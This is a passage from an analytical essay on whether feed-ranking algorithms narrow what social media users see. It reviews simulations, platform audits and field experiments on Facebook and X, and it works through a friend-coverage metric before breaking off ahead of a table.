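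Gottron and Schwagereit worried that hubs (well-connected users) with one-sided feeds would pass the bias on to everyone around them. But in Perra and Rocha's model, networks with hubs were less prone to echo chambers than networks in which everyone had a similar number of friends, because the hubs made it harder for the ranking to hide the minority opinion. The two findings are compatible, since a hub can have a narrow feed and still connect its friends to people they would not otherwise hear from, but the second weakens the worry that hubs spread bias.

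Other models also build in the bias as an assumption. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one by Sîrbu and colleagues in which a single parameter sets how strongly a recommender favours contact between like-minded users. Opinions polarised more as the parameter increased. Pansanella and colleagues extended the model to other kinds of network and found that the effect was stronger when users had fewer connections. These results show what follows if recommenders favour agreement, but not whether real recommenders do so or how strongly.

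*The triple-filter bubble* (Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz, 2019) examined whether the same outcome could arise without ranking. It compared twelve scenarios with different combinations of filtering by the individual, by friends and by software. Echo chambers formed even without filtering by friends or software, as long as users had a confirmation bias and information came through channels that reached much of the population. Adding those filters made the echo chambers more distinct and less connected, which suggests that ranking makes an existing tendency worse.

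Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, goes further and produces segregation among simulated users who have no preference for like-minded company. An earlier preprint, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), sets out the basic model. A hundred agents with fixed opinions are spread over 20 groups. At each step, one agent meets ten others from its group and moves to a random group if too few agree with it. If agents leave only when at most one of the ten agrees, about 1% of these meetings in an evenly split group lead to a departure. Yet over 100,000 steps the groups become almost completely one-sided, because every departure leaves the remaining minority smaller. In the extended model, personalisation can even reduce segregation, since users who see more agreement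 are less likely to leave. According to the preprint, the cascade is unlikely on X or Facebook, where people mostly follow individuals, because it depends on people leaving whole groups.

These models show that we cannot infer that ranking produced a feed or network just because it is one-sided. The narrowing view could still be true, because it requires only that ranking is one cause among several.

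The newest simulations use language models as the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the 2016 design because it also measures exposure over many rounds of feedback. The researchers gave about 5,000 agents Amazon customers' purchase histories for office products, and about 20,000 agents histories for toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every agent five products, the agent chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. They tested two conventional recommenders, which score each product separately, and two generative ones, which generate a product's code piece by piece.

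The range of product categories shown to each agent shrank in almost every case, though generally more slowly with the generative recommenders. The one clear exception was a generative recommender whose variety, at one level of detail in the toy catalogue, stayed about 50% above its starting point. The conventional recommenders also made different agents' lists more alike, which fits poorly with Pariser's fear of a "unique universe" for each person.

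Agents in this simulation have to pick one of the five products even when the list is poor, so each round gives the recommender more evidence in favour of a product it has just shown. Yang and colleagues also measure the decline from the first round, when the lists were already personalised. They can therefore show that feedback narrows a recommender's output over time, but not how that output compares with an unranked selection.

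*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) reports the same direction of change for films. After repeated retraining, a recommender offered simulated viewers fewer genres, and the top genre took up more of the list. The researchers treated this as a sign that their simulator was realistic, reasoning that real recommenders commonly have this effect. That is a reasonable test of a simulator, but citing the result as evidence that real recommenders narrow what people see would be circular.

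In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) had groups of 12 agents write posts over six rounds. Some agents saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes, and others saw only the topic. The agents with a feed ended up writing slightly more similar posts, by about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But the control agents saw no posts, so the effect could come from reading other people's posts in any order. Usman and Williamson note this and recommend adding a group that sees an unranked feed.

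In the other experiment, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared agents who heard only from their friends with agents who also got recommended contacts or posts. Average polarisation and extremity were higher with recommendations, by up to 0.12 in the main experiments, where opinions ran from −1 to +1. But the recommendations were added to the friends' posts without hiding any, and the agents who got them heard from more people than the control group did. This cannot count as narrowed exposure, even though opinions moved in the direction that critics of filter bubbles fear.

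Language-model agents write more naturally than agents that draw words from a topic model, but the results can still depend on choices that have little to do with the theory. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should test for this before they draw conclusions. In one of its case studies, 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation while the researchers vary settings such as the number of posts in the feed, how many rounds an agent remembers and how often it is active, to see whether the measured echo chambers change. The 2016 simulation would benefit from the same tests, starting with feed length and the handling of old messages.

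## The case that ranking widens the feed or matters less than users' own choices

Gottron and Schwagereit gave their simulated users friends with all sorts of interests, so the filter had plenty of variety to remove. Real people tend to follow people like themselves. On the opposing view, those choices cause most of the narrowing before any software scores a post. Ranking then makes little further difference, or even offsets some of that narrowing, because services such as X add posts from unfollowed accounts that the user would otherwise have missed.

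Ranking can also widen the feed without adding strangers' posts, because a chronological feed gives people space in proportion to how much they post. Suppose Nora has ten friends, of whom Ann posts 20 times a day and the other nine post once each. If Nora sees only the newest five posts at each refresh, Ann will usually have written three or four of them, and Nora will hear from two or three friends. A ranked feed that limited Ann to one post could show Nora five friends, which would roughly double her active social context (ASC, the share of friends heard from).

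### Facebook's study of its own users

The best-known evidence that choices matter more than ranking is over ten years old, and Facebook has changed a great deal since. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tracked political news among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They scored 226,000 stories on subjects such as politics and world affairs, shared between July 2014 and January 2015, by the average politics of the users who shared each one. A story shared mainly by conservatives counted as "cross-cutting" for liberals, and vice versa. The score therefore reflects who shared a story, which may not match the story's slant.

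The researchers then compared the stories that friends shared with those that appeared in the feed and those that users clicked on. They also estimated what users would have seen if random people had supplied their news. A summary for the company's research blog, by Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, gives these figures:

| Cross-cutting share of political news | Liberals | Conservatives |
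|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

(The paper itself has 24% and 35% in the second row.)

Ranking reduced the share of cross-cutting stories each group saw by about one percentage point. For liberals, almost all the narrowing happened before ranking, because their friends shared so little that conservatives liked. For conservatives, what their friends shared and what they chose to click both mattered more than ranking. Among people whose friends had shared at least one cross-cutting story and one that matched their own politics, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story in their feed and 54% clicked on one, although one story in six months is a low bar.

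Facebook announced that the friends people choose and the stories they click on mattered more than ranking. The part about clicks is doubtful for liberals. When friends had shared both kinds of story, ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one. After adjusting for people clicking more on posts near the top, the researchers found that liberals were only 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they saw. For conservatives, the figures were 5% for ranking and 17% for clicking. So individual choice outweighed ranking for liberals only if having like-minded friends counts as a choice. That is debatable, since Bakshy and colleagues point out that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work.

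The study also could not fully separate ranking from choice. Past clicks influence the ranking, and what a user sees depends on both the order of the posts and how far they scroll. Only 9% of American users stated their politics, and they may not resemble the rest. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which funded the study. They state that the company placed no restrictions on it beyond its data policy and ethics review.

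Friends' shares gave users 3.8 billion chances to see a political story, and a story appeared on screen in 903 million of those cases. The researchers mention these numbers only in passing, but they are the most useful ones for measuring narrowing in general. Users missed about three quarters of the political news their friends shared, yet the political mix of what they saw was close to the mix of what was shared. Selection this heavy could still affect other measures, such as how many different friends the stories came from, which the study does not report.

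### The Twitter audit of 2020

The strongest evidence that ranking widens a feed comes from *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021), a test-account audit of Twitter (now X). The researchers ran their own accounts and recorded what the platform showed them.

The researchers wanted their eight test accounts to resemble real users. They took a random sample of 10,000 accounts that followed members of the US Congress and sorted the public ones into left and right by which party's politicians they followed. They then grouped users who followed similar accounts, which produced four communities on each side. From each community they picked the user whose list of followed accounts was most like those of the other members, and set up a test account to follow the same list. On average, the test accounts followed over 96% of the accounts on their lists. Some private accounts did not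 accept the request, and several public ones blocked the test account.

From 10 April to 11 May 2020, a program opened the ranked and the chronological feed of every test account at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. and saved the first 50 posts of each. These are the averages over the eight accounts:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts seen during the month | 663 | 1,169 |
| Posts from the ten most frequent accounts | 52% | 24% |
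| Posts in the ten largest topic clusters | 84% | 89% |
| Posts from accounts that reached both political sides | 31% | 18% |
| Posts with a link to another website | 51% | 18% |

The first two rows support the widening view, and the effect was large. The researchers also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account gets equal space and approaches 1 when one account gets nearly all of it. Ranking lowered it from 0.72 to 0.59 on average, and it fell for all eight test accounts, partly because ranking gave less space to accounts that post constantly. For example, CNN made up 10% of one test account's chronological feed but only 3% of its ranked feed.

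On the other measures, the same ranked feeds were narrower. Bandy and Diakopoulos sorted the posts into 134 topic clusters with a relative of LDA (the topic model used in the 2016 simulation) that assigns each short text to a single topic. For every test account, the ten largest clusters took up more of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. This may partly reflect more small talk rather than fewer subjects, because the largest cluster, a catch-all of posts with words such as "like", "today" and "good", made up 37% of the chronological feed and 50% of the ranked one. The ranked feed still looks slightly narrower without that cluster. By a rough calculation from the averages, the next nine clusters held about 75% of the other posts in the chronological feed and 78% in the ranked one.

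Some subjects also lost more space than others. At the height of the first wave of COVID-19, posts about health fell from 12% to 8% of the feed and posts about deaths from 5% to 2%, while posts about the politics of the pandemic rose from 15% to 17%.

The political result depends on whether one counts posts or accounts. An account "reached both sides" if it was popular in a left-leaning and a right-leaning community, or if it appeared in the feeds of test accounts on both sides. Posts from such accounts made up a smaller share of the ranked feeds for all but the most right-leaning of the eight test accounts. But the number of accounts that appeared in feeds on both sides rose from 110 to 287 with ranking.

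Bandy and Diakopoulos, like Bakshy and colleagues, attribute the political divide mainly to the accounts people follow. That explains why the two sides' feeds differed in the first place, but not why ranking made shared accounts rarer, since each test account followed the same people in its ranked and chronological feeds. Posts from unfollowed accounts can explain the drop. They made up 55% of the ranked feed on average, and only 9% of them came from accounts that reached both sides, compared with 18% for the ranked feed overall. A rough calculation from these averages puts the share among the remaining posts at about 29%, close to the 31% in the chronological feed. Ranking the followed accounts' posts therefore seems to have changed the political mix very little. Nearly all the change came from the unfollowed accounts that Twitter added, which it chose partly by what people in the user's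 network were reacting to.

### Why the audit does not refute the simulation

The increase from 663 to 1,169 accounts doesn't rule out that the narrowing in the simulation also happens on a real service. Every message in the simulation came from a friend, whereas between 47% and 65% of the posts in each ranked Twitter feed came from unfollowed accounts. That left friends with fewer than half of the 50 places on average, so the number of friends who appeared could have fallen even as the total number of accounts nearly doubled.

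We don't know whether they did, because Bandy and Diakopoulos don't report a separate count of followed accounts, and we can't work it out from their totals. The test accounts followed fewer than 400 accounts on average, so even the chronological figure of 663 must include many accounts they didn't follow, presumably because friends had reposted them.

The test accounts also never clicked on, liked or replied to anything, so the audit measured what Twitter showed to somebody who followed accounts but had no history of reactions. In the simulation, those reactions narrow the feed. A user might therefore get a broad feed in the first month and a much narrower one after a year of liking the same few people.

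The model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that a ranked feed could bring in strangers and favour a few friends at the same time. It predicts that switching off ranking would reduce users' engagement on average but spread it more evenly over the accounts they already follow. With ranking, more engagement goes to the accounts that similar users favour. The result concerns reactions, so it is only indirect evidence about which friends a feed shows.

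A chronological feed in which ten accounts write half the posts is a poor standard of breadth. The audit therefore undermines the assumption, often made by people who think ranking narrows the feed, that the feed would be broad without it.

### What happens with real users

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared X's ranked and chronological feeds for people who did click. The 243 participants, all American users of X, installed a browser extension in late 2023 that recorded the posts on their screens. After a week of normal use, the extension restricted them to the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order.

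Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that the ranked feed would show news from more like-minded and more extreme sources. They found the opposite on both counts. They measured like-mindedness by multiplying a user's politics, on a scale from −3 to +3, by a rating of the news source's slant, on a scale from −42 to +42. An extremely liberal user (−3) who sees a link to the *New York Times* (−8.13) gets a score of 24.39. Average scores were 2.82 points higher in the chronological week, a modest difference. The paper's abstract also describes the news in the ranked feed as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

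These results cover very few posts. Only 0.94% of the posts participants saw in the ranked week linked to a news site, compared with 3.26% in the chronological week. A ranked feed can therefore have a more balanced mix of news and still show less news from the other side. In the week of normal use, right-leaning outlets supplied 2.7% of the news links in left-leaning users' ranked feeds and 1.5% in their chronological ones, but news links of any kind were nearly five times as common in the chronological feed. If left-leaning users saw an average amount of news, 10,000 posts would include about 4 links to right-leaning outlets in the ranked feed and about 11 in the chronological feed (calculated here from the percentages).

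The study also found that most of the posts participants saw on X came from outside their main feeds, which supports the emphasis on choice. In the week of normal use, the ranked feed supplied only 24% of the posts they saw and the chronological feed 9%. The other two thirds came from elsewhere on X, such as profile pages and communities.

A newer analysis complicates the 2020 finding that ranking shows people more accounts. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used ranked and chronological feeds that other researchers had collected from the same people at the same times in February 2023. They matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 similar right-leaning ones. The ranked feeds contained 11,800 different accounts in total, and the chronological feeds contained 22,900. However, the data include fewer posts from the ranked feeds, which would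 lower the number of accounts even if ranking had no effect.

The ranked feeds also centred more on a few accounts. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 179 of the 376 ranked feeds and 94 of the chronological ones. Bandy and Diakopoulos measured concentration as the share of one person's feed that the top accounts filled, whereas Efstratiou and colleagues measured how many people saw the same account. If everybody sees Musk, their feeds become more alike, which is nearly the opposite of the private universe that Pariser feared.

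The ranked feeds were also less divided by party. On a scale where 0 means people have no more accounts in common with their own side than with the other, the ranked feeds scored 0.06 and the chronological feeds 0.15. Efstratiou and colleagues connect this with other recent findings that users' preferences divide people more than software does. They cite Duskin and colleagues' 2024 audit of Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow, in which test accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks than accounts that took them.

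The effect of ranking may also depend on how strong it is. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a model based on 18,076 Twitter users who reposted messages from members of Congress between 2014 and 2018. In the model, users with very little ranking stay limited to the subjects their own networks cover. A modest amount brings in subjects that are rare in those networks, so the average user shares posts on a wider range. Stronger ranking narrows the range again. If this is right, ranking has no single effect, even on one platform, and a company could go from widening the feed to narrowing it by changing a setting. However, the model covers only what people pass on, and only posts by politicians.

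### Bruns's case against the concept

Bruns would go further and let the term "filter bubble" fade into obscurity. One reason is that the concept is so vague that every research team has had to make up its own definition. He also thinks the evidence is against filter bubbles, except in a few unusual groups.

Much of his evidence is about how people are connected. Maps of who follows whom on Twitter in Australia and Norway show clusters around interests such as sport and politics, but few of these clusters are cut off from the rest. Before the 2017 German election, an analysis for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that followers of rival parties' Facebook pages had pages about news, entertainment and sport in common. Only followers of the far-right AfD differed much. In a 2016 American survey, just 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks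 shared their politics.

Bruns adds that even people with extreme views see plenty from the other side. Readers of white supremacist websites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times* or similar outlets, and such readers often consult them to keep an eye on their opponents. He argues that the filter that matters is "in our heads", and therefore regards the alarm about software as a moral panic that distracts from the social causes of polarisation. He also cites research on the United States between 1996 and 2016, which found that polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

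This is a strong case against the idea that software has shut most people into separate political worlds, but a much weaker one against claims about what a feed shows. Maps of who follows whom and surveys about people's networks describe the candidate pool, but they don't show which of those people get past the ranking cut-off. The Facebook study is better evidence for Bruns's conclusion because it compared what friends shared with what appeared in the feed, but only for the politics of news stories.

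Bruns also asks how Facebook could favour a user's political allies if the user's network is mixed and mostly not about politics. The filters in the 2016 simulation suggest that software can do this without knowing who the allies are. If Nora likes Ann's posts more often than Ben's, an author-based filter will rank Ann's posts higher, whether the reason is politics, cycling or Ann's sense of humour. Feeds in that simulation narrowed even though the friendships were thoroughly mixed.

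His complaint about definitions is widely shared. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022), a review of the research, also attributes contrasting results to the ambiguity of the original idea. But the term can be made precise, and several researchers have tried. Albert and colleagues accept the criticism and distinguish three types of bubble, which makes it possible to compare findings about the same type.

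*Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) offers an index of filter bubble effects based on a survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users, who rated statements such as one on whether opinions in their feed reinforced their beliefs. The respondents were volunteers, fewer than 7% of those who opened the survey finished it, and nobody recorded their feeds. People can't report on posts they never saw, so an index of this kind can't be used to answer Bruns.

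*Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a more promising definition from Michiels and colleagues. They say a technological filter bubble exists when a system's recommendations to a user become less diverse over time, "in any dimension of diversity", because of choices by those involved in the recommending. Researchers can test for this by recording a feed repeatedly. However, "any dimension" is too broad. A feed that gained hundreds of new authors but lost a few subjects would count as a bubble, and with enough measures almost every feed would lose diversity on at least one. Researchers who use this definition should therefore choose the dimension before looking at the data.

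## The case that breadth is not where the harm lies

One view is that a broad feed can still mislead, because the harm depends on which side its posts take, how hostile they are and how they affect the reader's opinions. People who argue about whether ranking narrows the feed, by contrast, mostly agree that a broad feed would be better.

Suppose Nora's ten friends have all posted about a mayoral debate. Six say the mayor won and four say she lost. One feed shows Nora five posts saying the mayor won, while another shows three of those and two saying she lost. Nora hears from half her friends either way, so her active social context (ASC) is 0.5 in both feeds. The core-interest share (CR) is the same, since every post is about local politics, and active vocabulary (AV) might differ only by the word "lost". If the posts in the one-sided feed also insulted the mayor's opponents, the insults would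 add new words and raise AV, making that feed look broader.

### An experiment with X's two feeds

The best evidence that such differences matter comes from a field experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In July 2023 the researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling firm YouGov, and randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed. They paid participants to stay on that feed until a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people completed.

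Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching ranking on, among 1,206 people, and of switching it off, among 3,759:

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
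| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

(The first row is an average score for how far people prioritised issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The others are shares of people.)

People who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on all three questions than people who stayed on the chronological one. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect is small and seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. An effect of the same size would probably have shown up, because three times as many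 people took part in that comparison.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in the chronological and ranked feeds of some participants. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The share of conservative posts rose only from 14.6% to 17.1% and that of liberal posts from 32% to 33%, so liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the ranked feed by nearly two to one.

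By one measure of breadth, the ranked feed was more varied than the chronological one. With posts sorted into conservative, liberal and non-political, entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.92 for the ranked feed and 0.89 for the chronological one (a new calculation from the averages for all users). Democrats also saw more from the other side, as conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their ranked feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one. Neither result would worry someone looking only for a filter bubble.

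A conservative shift is not a harm in itself, and ranking could push opinion the other way on another service. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) had found a similar tilt before the purchase. Twitter had kept a control group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted posts by mainstream-right legislators more than posts by mainstream-left ones.

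The tilt may be a by-product of ranking by popularity. In the 2023 experiment, the average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributes the effect to the algorithm amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting.

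### Why switching back changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that ranking changes which accounts people follow, and that people keep following them after they leave the ranked feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching ranking off made no significant difference to the kinds of account people followed.

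The new accounts also changed what people would see without ranking. In chronological feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had not.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the gap between 11.7% and 8.0% amounts to roughly ten people. The researchers also didn't turn ranking on and then off again for anyone, which would have directly tested whether the effect lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react more strongly to ranking than those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences did not change the results, but it can't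 rule out differences in personality.

If the mechanism is real, it weakens the claim that users' own choices matter more than ranking. Bakshy and colleagues treated the make-up of a user's network as prior to ranking, but on X, earlier ranking may have helped to produce that network. Comparing a user's ranked and chronological feeds on the same day would then understate the effect of ranking, because both feeds would contain accounts the user had discovered through ranking.

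Ranking could also change what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn which messages spread and gradually post more of them. A chronological feed would carry those messages too, so comparing it with a ranked feed would miss this effect as well.

### Slanted news in Germany and the United States

The X experiment changed many things about the feed at once. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, tried to isolate political slant by using their own news recommenders. They tested 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Every article was about migration, so CR would have been about the same for every recommender.

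The researchers first asked other people to rate the articles, and used the ratings to learn what left-wing, centrist, right-wing and politically uninterested readers liked. Participants then repeatedly chose one article to read from a list of six. A slanted recommender suggested articles liked by people whose politics were similar to the participant's, while a balanced one took half its suggestions from articles liked by the other groups. Both also favoured articles similar to those the participant had already chosen. A control group got random articles.

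Participants then answered twelve questions about immigration, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from the middle of the scale. In both countries, the slanted recommender made political moderates' answers more extreme than random articles did. For someone exactly in the political centre, the published coefficients imply a difference of about 0.13 points in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in each. (These two figures are calculated here because the paper's headline coefficient of 0.17 applies to a person with an extremity of 0, which no one can score on a scale that starts at 1.) The effect appeared smaller for people with more extreme politics, but that difference was not statistically significant.

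The slanted recommender did not change affective polarisation in either country. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced it among moderates (by about 5.5 points out of 100 for a centrist, calculated the same way) and increased it among people with extreme views. In the United States, the balanced recommender had no significant effect.

These results are hard to attribute to slant alone, because participants partly undid the difference between the two recommenders. On a scale from 0 to 5, left-wing Germans read 2.84 articles endorsed by their own group when they used the slanted recommender, 2.82 when they used the balanced one and 1.22 when the selection was random. Only right-wing participants read clearly more of these articles with the slanted recommender than with the balanced one (4.84 against 2.04 in the United States). If reading such articles made moderates more extreme, the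 balanced recommender should have affected most of them nearly as much as the slanted one, but it had no significant effect on their views about immigration.

A larger set of experiments found even less effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, had 8,883 people watch videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube. In the main experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. For some, three of the four took the same side as the last video, and for others, two did. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

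The null result counts against the idea that one-sided recommendations quickly make most people more extreme. It doesn't contradict a seven-week experiment in which people could follow new accounts, because a viewing session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes.

### Hostile posts

The case that tone matters is somewhat stronger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025) collected the top ten posts from the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 people in February 2023. The ranked feeds contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and people said the posts made them feel worse about that side. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed data from the same project, so ranking had made the feeds less divided by party as well as more hostile.

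Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts people said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader. If so, improving the tone of a feed could make it narrower.

X may even favour posts that clash with its users' values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 users with their survey answers about their personal values. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts that matched them, because people tend to react to what provokes them. This is close to the opposite of what Pariser expected, which was that software would reinforce people's views. X may have changed since then. A Chinese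 news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), quotes the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that X now recommends about a tenth as much anger-provoking material.

Two experiments tested whether changing a feed's tone changes how people feel. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. People whose extension moved these posts far down the feed felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group. People who saw more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder.

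*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people. Over six months, five alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. Two of the rankings individually had a significant effect on polarisation. One moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, which supports the argument about tone. The other added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political positions, so variety may also have helped, but the outlets' credibility could explain the result equally well. An earlier Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources left polarisation unchanged.

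### What measuring breadth is still good for

Researchers who measure breadth can reply that narrowing matters for its own sake. If Ben falls ill and Nora never sees his posts about it, she has lost something even if her politics stay the same. She also loses the chance to discover a subject she didn't know she would like. The experiments on opinion neither refute nor support this argument. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, found no effect on well-being but did not report how many friends people heard from, so their finding is weak evidence about the harm of losing touch.

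Ludwig and colleagues also set out a democratic argument for breadth, that people who encounter a range of views become better informed and more tolerant. The effect of balanced news on moderate Germans fits this argument, but its effect on Germans with extreme views does not.

Another reply is that breadth is easier to measure than opinion, because researchers can calculate it from a record of the feed without asking anyone what they believe. Gauthier and colleagues had to survey thousands of people twice to detect a small change in opinion. But researchers can also measure slant and tone from the feed. Gauthier and colleagues had a language model label posts as conservative or liberal, and Milli and colleagues used one to judge hostility. Counting friends and words is still simpler, because nobody has to decide what counts as conservative or hostile.

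The last reply is that narrowing can be a sign of slant. If a few accounts dominate a feed, their opinions do too, and a researcher who noticed the concentration would know which accounts to check. The prominence of Musk's account in the February 2023 feeds gives this some support. But ASC would hardly change, because Musk adds at most one author to each person's feed.

Narrowing also misses too much to be a good warning sign. In the 2020 Twitter audit, posts from accounts that reached both political sides became rarer even though ranking showed people more accounts. In the *Nature* experiment, the conservative tilt came with a more varied political mix.

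## Whether people hear from fewer friends

One measure of whether people are losing touch with friends is active social context (ASC), the share of a user's friends who wrote at least one of the posts in a refresh. ASC falls as people add friends, even if the feed doesn't favour some friends over others, so a low value alone is not evidence of a filter bubble.

### Why more friends means a lower ASC

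Suppose that Nora has *n* friends who all post equally often, and that her feed picks 20 of their posts at random. The chance that a given post is not by Ben is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that none of the 20 is by Ben is that number to the power of 20. This gives:

```
expected number of friends heard from = n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^20)
expected ASC                          = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^20
```

For ten refreshes, the power is 200. (The formula and the figures below are original calculations and come from no published study of feeds.)

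| Friends | Expected number heard from in one refresh | Expected ASC | Expected ASC over ten refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 19.6 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

If Nora went from 100 friends to 500, her ASC would drop by more than three quarters, although she would hear from slightly more people at each refresh. If ASC fell across a platform, a researcher would first have to check whether users had added friends.

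Gottron and Schwagereit mostly avoid this problem. They plot ASC_h, the long-window version of ASC, only for the best-connected group, and compare their two filters within it. The number of friends therefore can't explain why the author-based filter did worse, though it could explain a difference in ASC between that group and the rest of the network.

### Two ways to repair the measure

One fix is to divide by the number of friends who posted instead of the total number of friends. Suppose Nora has 500 friends, 60 of whom have posted since her last visit, and her feed shows posts from 15 of them. Her ASC is 0.03, but she has heard from a quarter of the friends who posted.

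That is still hard to interpret, because 20 posts can't come from more than 20 people. The other fix is to divide the number of friends heard from by the number expected under random selection. With 60 equally active friends, the formula gives about 17, so Nora has heard from 88% as many friends as a random feed would show her. Her feed is only slightly narrower than a random one, even though an ASC of 0.03 sounded alarming.

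Some friends post more than others, and ignoring this can make a feed look narrower than chance when it is broader. In the earlier example, Ann posts 20 times a day, Nora's nine other friends post once each, and the feed has room for five posts. If all ten friends were equally active, a random feed would show posts from about 4.1 of them on average. Because so many of the posts are Ann's, five drawn at random come from only about 2.5 friends on average. A feed with posts from three friends therefore falls below the equal-activity figure, even though it includes more friends than a random draw from the actual posts would.

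The real pool is the better standard for judging the effect of ranking, since only posts that exist can be ranked. To calculate it, a researcher can shuffle the candidate pool a thousand times by computer and count the friends in the top five or 20 posts each time.

Under both repairs, friends who stop posting drop out of the calculation. If Ben stops posting because ranking hides his posts and nobody reacts to them, the repaired score can go up. The plain count of friends is worth reporting too, because it would show this loss.

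### A fixed circle or a rotating one

Turnover separates a feed that always shows the same friends from one that rotates through many, because only the rotating feed's ASC_h rises above its ASC. The result depends on the length of the window. Suppose Nora's feed shows the same 20 friends for ten refreshes, then another 20 for the next ten, and so on. A window of ten refreshes could fall entirely within one such period, and her circle would look fixed. Over 50 refreshes, she would hear from all 100 friends.

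Even a random feed gets different scores at different lengths. This table uses a turnover scale on which 0 means the same friends every time and 1 means as many new ones as possible:

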